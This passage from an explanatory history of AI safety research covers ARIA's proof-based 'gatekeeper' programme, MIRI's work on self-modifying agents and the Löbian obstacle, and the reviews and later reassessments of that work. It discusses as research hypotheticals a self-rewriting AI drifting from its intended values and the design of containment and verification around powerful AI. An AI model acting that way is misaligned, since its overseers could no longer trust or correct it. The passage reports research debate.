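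ARIA then let the existing application projects finish but dropped the planned second round, which would have applied AI to physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees. That round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over as director while Dalrymple became an adviser, added in the revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

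The programme now uses AI to verify critical software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA promised "the safety standards we need for transformational AI" on an earlier version of its page, but on the current one it emphasises the resilience of society. It changed course before building and testing a gatekeeper around a powerful general AI, so the programme has not settled whether adequate world models are possible. The new direction also relies on people to get the specifications right. Ammann writes that as proof becomes automatic, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme is developing ways for people to inspect them.

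In its new call for proposals, ARIA (2026) argues that proof can remove whole classes of attack and let defenders concentrate on the rest, though it does not promise complete security. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced £20 million for this work, and ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also accepting further proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect lists the awards as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA has a separate group attack each verified system.

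One of the earlier application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed and at least 11 as active. The toolkit was still under construction in December 2026, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

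## What the researchers and their reviewers concluded

The people who worked on these designs expected less of proof than outsiders often assumed. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, used examples from cryptography to explain the limits of proof in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption method that squares a message and keeps the remainder after division by a large number n. Rabin proved that anyone who can reverse this efficiently can also find the factors of n, which mathematicians believe to be very hard, so people called the method "provably secure".

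Ron Rivest soon pointed out that Rabin's theorem, though true, did not cover an attacker who could ask for decryptions. Suppose n is 77. The attacker squares 2 and tricks the owner of the secret key into decrypting the result, 4. The owner may answer 9, because 9² = 81 also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. The difference between 9 and 2 is 7, a factor of 77, so the attacker can read every message. Muehlhauser also described a 2007 signature scheme whose four-page security proof contained a mistake, which let other researchers break the scheme two years later.

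He concluded that proof could increase confidence but not provide certainty, because nobody could be sure that a definition of "friendliness" included everything people care about, or that a complex proof was free of errors.

### Whether MIRI planned to prove an AI friendly

Many people believed that MIRI planned to build a "provably Friendly" AI. Muehlhauser wrote that the staff tried to avoid that phrase and that he could find no example of Yudkowsky using it. A year later he added some close matches that a reader had sent him. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" and said that the only way he could see to aim precisely enough was to build a mind whose self-modifications were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". A mailing-list comment from 2005 shows that he meant proofs about the AI's rewrites of itself, like the proofs engineers produce for processor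 designs.

The proofs would therefore cover the AI's code, and not, as commonly believed, everything it did in the world. But MIRI did consider proof necessary. Muehlhauser's article summed up its message as "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work", although a footnote allowed that only the AI's top layer of control might need such proofs.

In an online discussion in 2014, Muehlhauser gave a different reason for the focus on logic. He said logic was a good language for simple models of problems that nobody yet understood, whereas testing required more knowledge of the future system than anyone had. A critic replied that MIRI's conclusion was suspect because MIRI had kept it while changing the reason for it.

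But the second reason had already come up in 2013, when Yudkowsky said that the tiling paper was far from how a realistic AI would work. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant from MIRI expected the fastest route to human-level AI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning", unlike a system designed for safety from the start. Yudkowsky also wrote that it was neither obvious nor certain that work on Löb's theorem would lead closer to a safe AI. He valued the work because a proof either succeeds or fails, which makes it a better guide than intuition.

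Fallenstein made a stronger case for proof in an online exchange with Steinhardt. Fallenstein considered a computer copy of Steinhardt's brain that tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself. If the copy relied on careful human judgement, Fallenstein expected it either to end up with different values or to realise that it could not be confident enough to continue. Formal verification was the only way Fallenstein knew to make most of the changes safely.

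Steinhardt answered that an AI could choose rewrites that are easy to check. It could sort the possible states of the world into a few groups, list every possible move between groups, and examine that short list instead of the full program. Fallenstein replied that the first AI would have to approve a process that might lead to a millionth AI, designed by a much more intelligent machine on principles the first could not understand. Only a general argument about how each AI came to be built could cover that case, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such an argument.

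Steinhardt wanted a concrete example of a system with this problem. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody knew how to write a general AI that rewrites itself. The mathematics could not settle their disagreement, because neither of them could describe the machine they disagreed about.

### Hibbard's criticism

Hibbard, who listed MIRI as one of his affiliations, took Muehlhauser's caution further. Besides arguing that proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities, he noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent must assume its own memory is reliable before it can trust any pattern in its observations. He also thought that achieving logical certainty was too inefficient to allow intelligent behaviour, and pointed out that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning.

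This is a good objection to a claimed proof that a town will stay dry, but a weaker one to a proof that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, because that theorem does not depend on the weather. Hibbard replied that an AI's internal states are also physical, so nobody can be certain of them either. However, hardware errors are much easier to control than the weather.

Hibbard also proposed a way to avoid the Löbian obstacle. He estimated that the universe can have at most 2^(10^124) states over the next trillion years, so an agent could reason in a theory about a finite number of objects. Such a theory is consistent, and checking every case would in principle settle any question in it. Gödel's second theorem does not apply in its usual form because the theory cannot express a statement about all possible proofs.

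That last feature is also the proposal's weakness. To trust its successor's proofs in general, a parent must make a statement about all of them, and in Hibbard's theory it can't. It would have to check the successor's behaviour case by case instead, and Hibbard acknowledged that a real agent would lack the resources for this and would miss many true statements.

He preferred to estimate and reduce the risk of failure. Designers would run a proposed AI in a simulated world and look at the futures it produced there. These futures would show what the AI was trying to achieve, though they would not be accurate forecasts.

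### The reviews of 2016

The most thorough outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI selected five recent results for it to examine and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured work by newer staff. Four concerned probabilities for mathematical statements. Only the fifth, Fallenstein and Kumar's software for model polymorphism, dealt directly with self-modification.

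Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers assigned to each. Seven professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unpublished and confidential, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy reviewed it from a presentation.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), its outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer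 also warned that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself, and that it might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. Kumar and Fallenstein later had trouble of this kind when their proofs for the Botworld robot grew too large.

Two of the advisers reviewed the same paper and doubted that the problem mattered in practice. One thought that an AI could avoid the problem by judging its own reliability from experience, as people do, but saw room for legitimate disagreement and rated the work about as promising as other safety research. The second called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but less promising than usual, because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. If the problem did arise, this adviser saw easier solutions, such as a long but finite countdown of formal systems, or separate modules that an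 agent could improve one at a time.

Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that MIRI had tried modules and found that they did not help. A finite countdown worked in a sense, but it did not fix the underlying problem, which was that the best theories of reasoning could not handle a reasoner that thinks about itself. Soares wrote that building real AI systems from theorem provers was "in no way the goal", and agreed that people would probably never prove strong claims about the AI they build.

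Soares traced the remaining disagreement to two questions. One was how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning. The other was whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. The most capable systems so far are large neural networks, which counts against Soares's view on the second question. Open Philanthropy's advisers had strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

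The reviews have limits as evidence. Christiano had worked with MIRI on the Löbian obstacle, and Steinhardt had publicly argued against its importance, so neither was new to the subject. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time to understand its aims. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders with few ways to tell good work from bad.

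Open Philanthropy admitted that its judgement was uncertain, and gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), it announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It also credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem and bringing people into the field, so the grants do not reflect its view of the research alone.

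Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda, estimated in 2017 that a mature version of it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if they did little other safety research. He lowered that to about 10% once he took other approaches into account. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a working AI system. But MIRI's researchers, whom he respected, were much more optimistic, and he gave weight to their view.

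### MIRI's changes of direction

In November 2018, *2018 Update* announced a new line of research alongside the older theory. MIRI's researchers were looking for a transparent alternative to the usual way of training neural networks and writing software to test their ideas. They planned to keep most results private. Soares described the purpose of both programmes as "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about AI without talking nonsense. Solving the theoretical problems was not meant to show directly how to build a safe AI.

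Soares also reported having "stumbled across" a solution to the original tiling problem and promised a paper. MIRI listed the paper as forthcoming in another post that year, but it does not seem to have appeared, so nobody outside MIRI can judge the solution.

The 2018 announcement was partly meant to recruit engineers, and said that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's view that the research had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, and thought it was moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the subject.

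This admission is more credible than the earlier optimism because it went against MIRI's interest. But it concerned the private research that began in 2017, not the tiling work or the Löbian obstacle. MIRI continued to publish other theoretical work that year.

From 2023 MIRI gave priority to persuading governments and the public to prevent dangerous AI. In June 2024 it announced that its agent-foundations team was leaving to work independently. It attributed the change to Soares and Yudkowsky's growing pessimism about such research producing significant results in time. Their judgement concerns the time available as much as the mathematics, and it does not imply that the theorems were wrong or that proof could never help.

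A MIRI employee was much more positive in a personal comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), calling the team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee was answering someone who had asked why donors should support MIRI, and so had a reason to present its record well. But the same employee conceded that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

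### Demski's change of view

Demski continued to work on tiling without funding, and in 2024 he knew of no one else from the earlier effort who was still working on it. In reply to a commenter on the call for research partners, he wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought probabilistic theorems could be strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also thought maximising expected value described an agent better than acting only on proof. He wanted to prove safety properties of the whole system and show that they would survive self-modification, rather than require a proof that each action is safe.

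Demski has worked on both approaches, so his judgement about where progress is likely is well informed, but he was recruiting for the alternative when he made it. His 2025 theorem still depends on the assumption that the agent trusts its own future choices.

He did not dismiss Löb's theorem altogether. He expected reasoning of that kind to matter for cooperation between agents, as it does for FairBot, but hoped to replace the theorem with a simpler result called Payor's lemma:

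If T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof takes five lines:

1. φ → (□φ → φ), which holds for any φ.
2. □φ → □(□φ → φ), because T can prove line 1 and combine it with a proof of φ.
3. □φ → φ, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□φ → φ), because T has now proved line 3.
5. φ, from line 4 and the assumption.

This proof needs no sentence that refers to itself, unlike the proof of Löb's theorem. To use it, let φ be "we all cooperate", and suppose each program cooperates if it can prove "if there is a proof that we all cooperate, then we will". The assumption then follows from the programs' code, so they cooperate.

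The commenter whom Demski was answering still considered the original obstacle important, and the 2024 paper on Löb-safe logics starts from it.

### Schmidhuber's later defence

Schmidhuber still supports formal proof search. In the Serious Science lecture, he argued that it makes sense even in an uncertain world because the machine's axioms already cover probability. Machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about expected rewards in random environments, and he saw no reason a machine with a general theorem prover could not do the same.

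This answers the objection that proof requires a predictable world. It does not answer Hibbard, because a machine can use the axioms of probability to calculate with its assumptions about the world, but not to determine whether those assumptions are true. The researchers' theorems have the same limitation, and people usually test an algorithm on real data before they rely on it.
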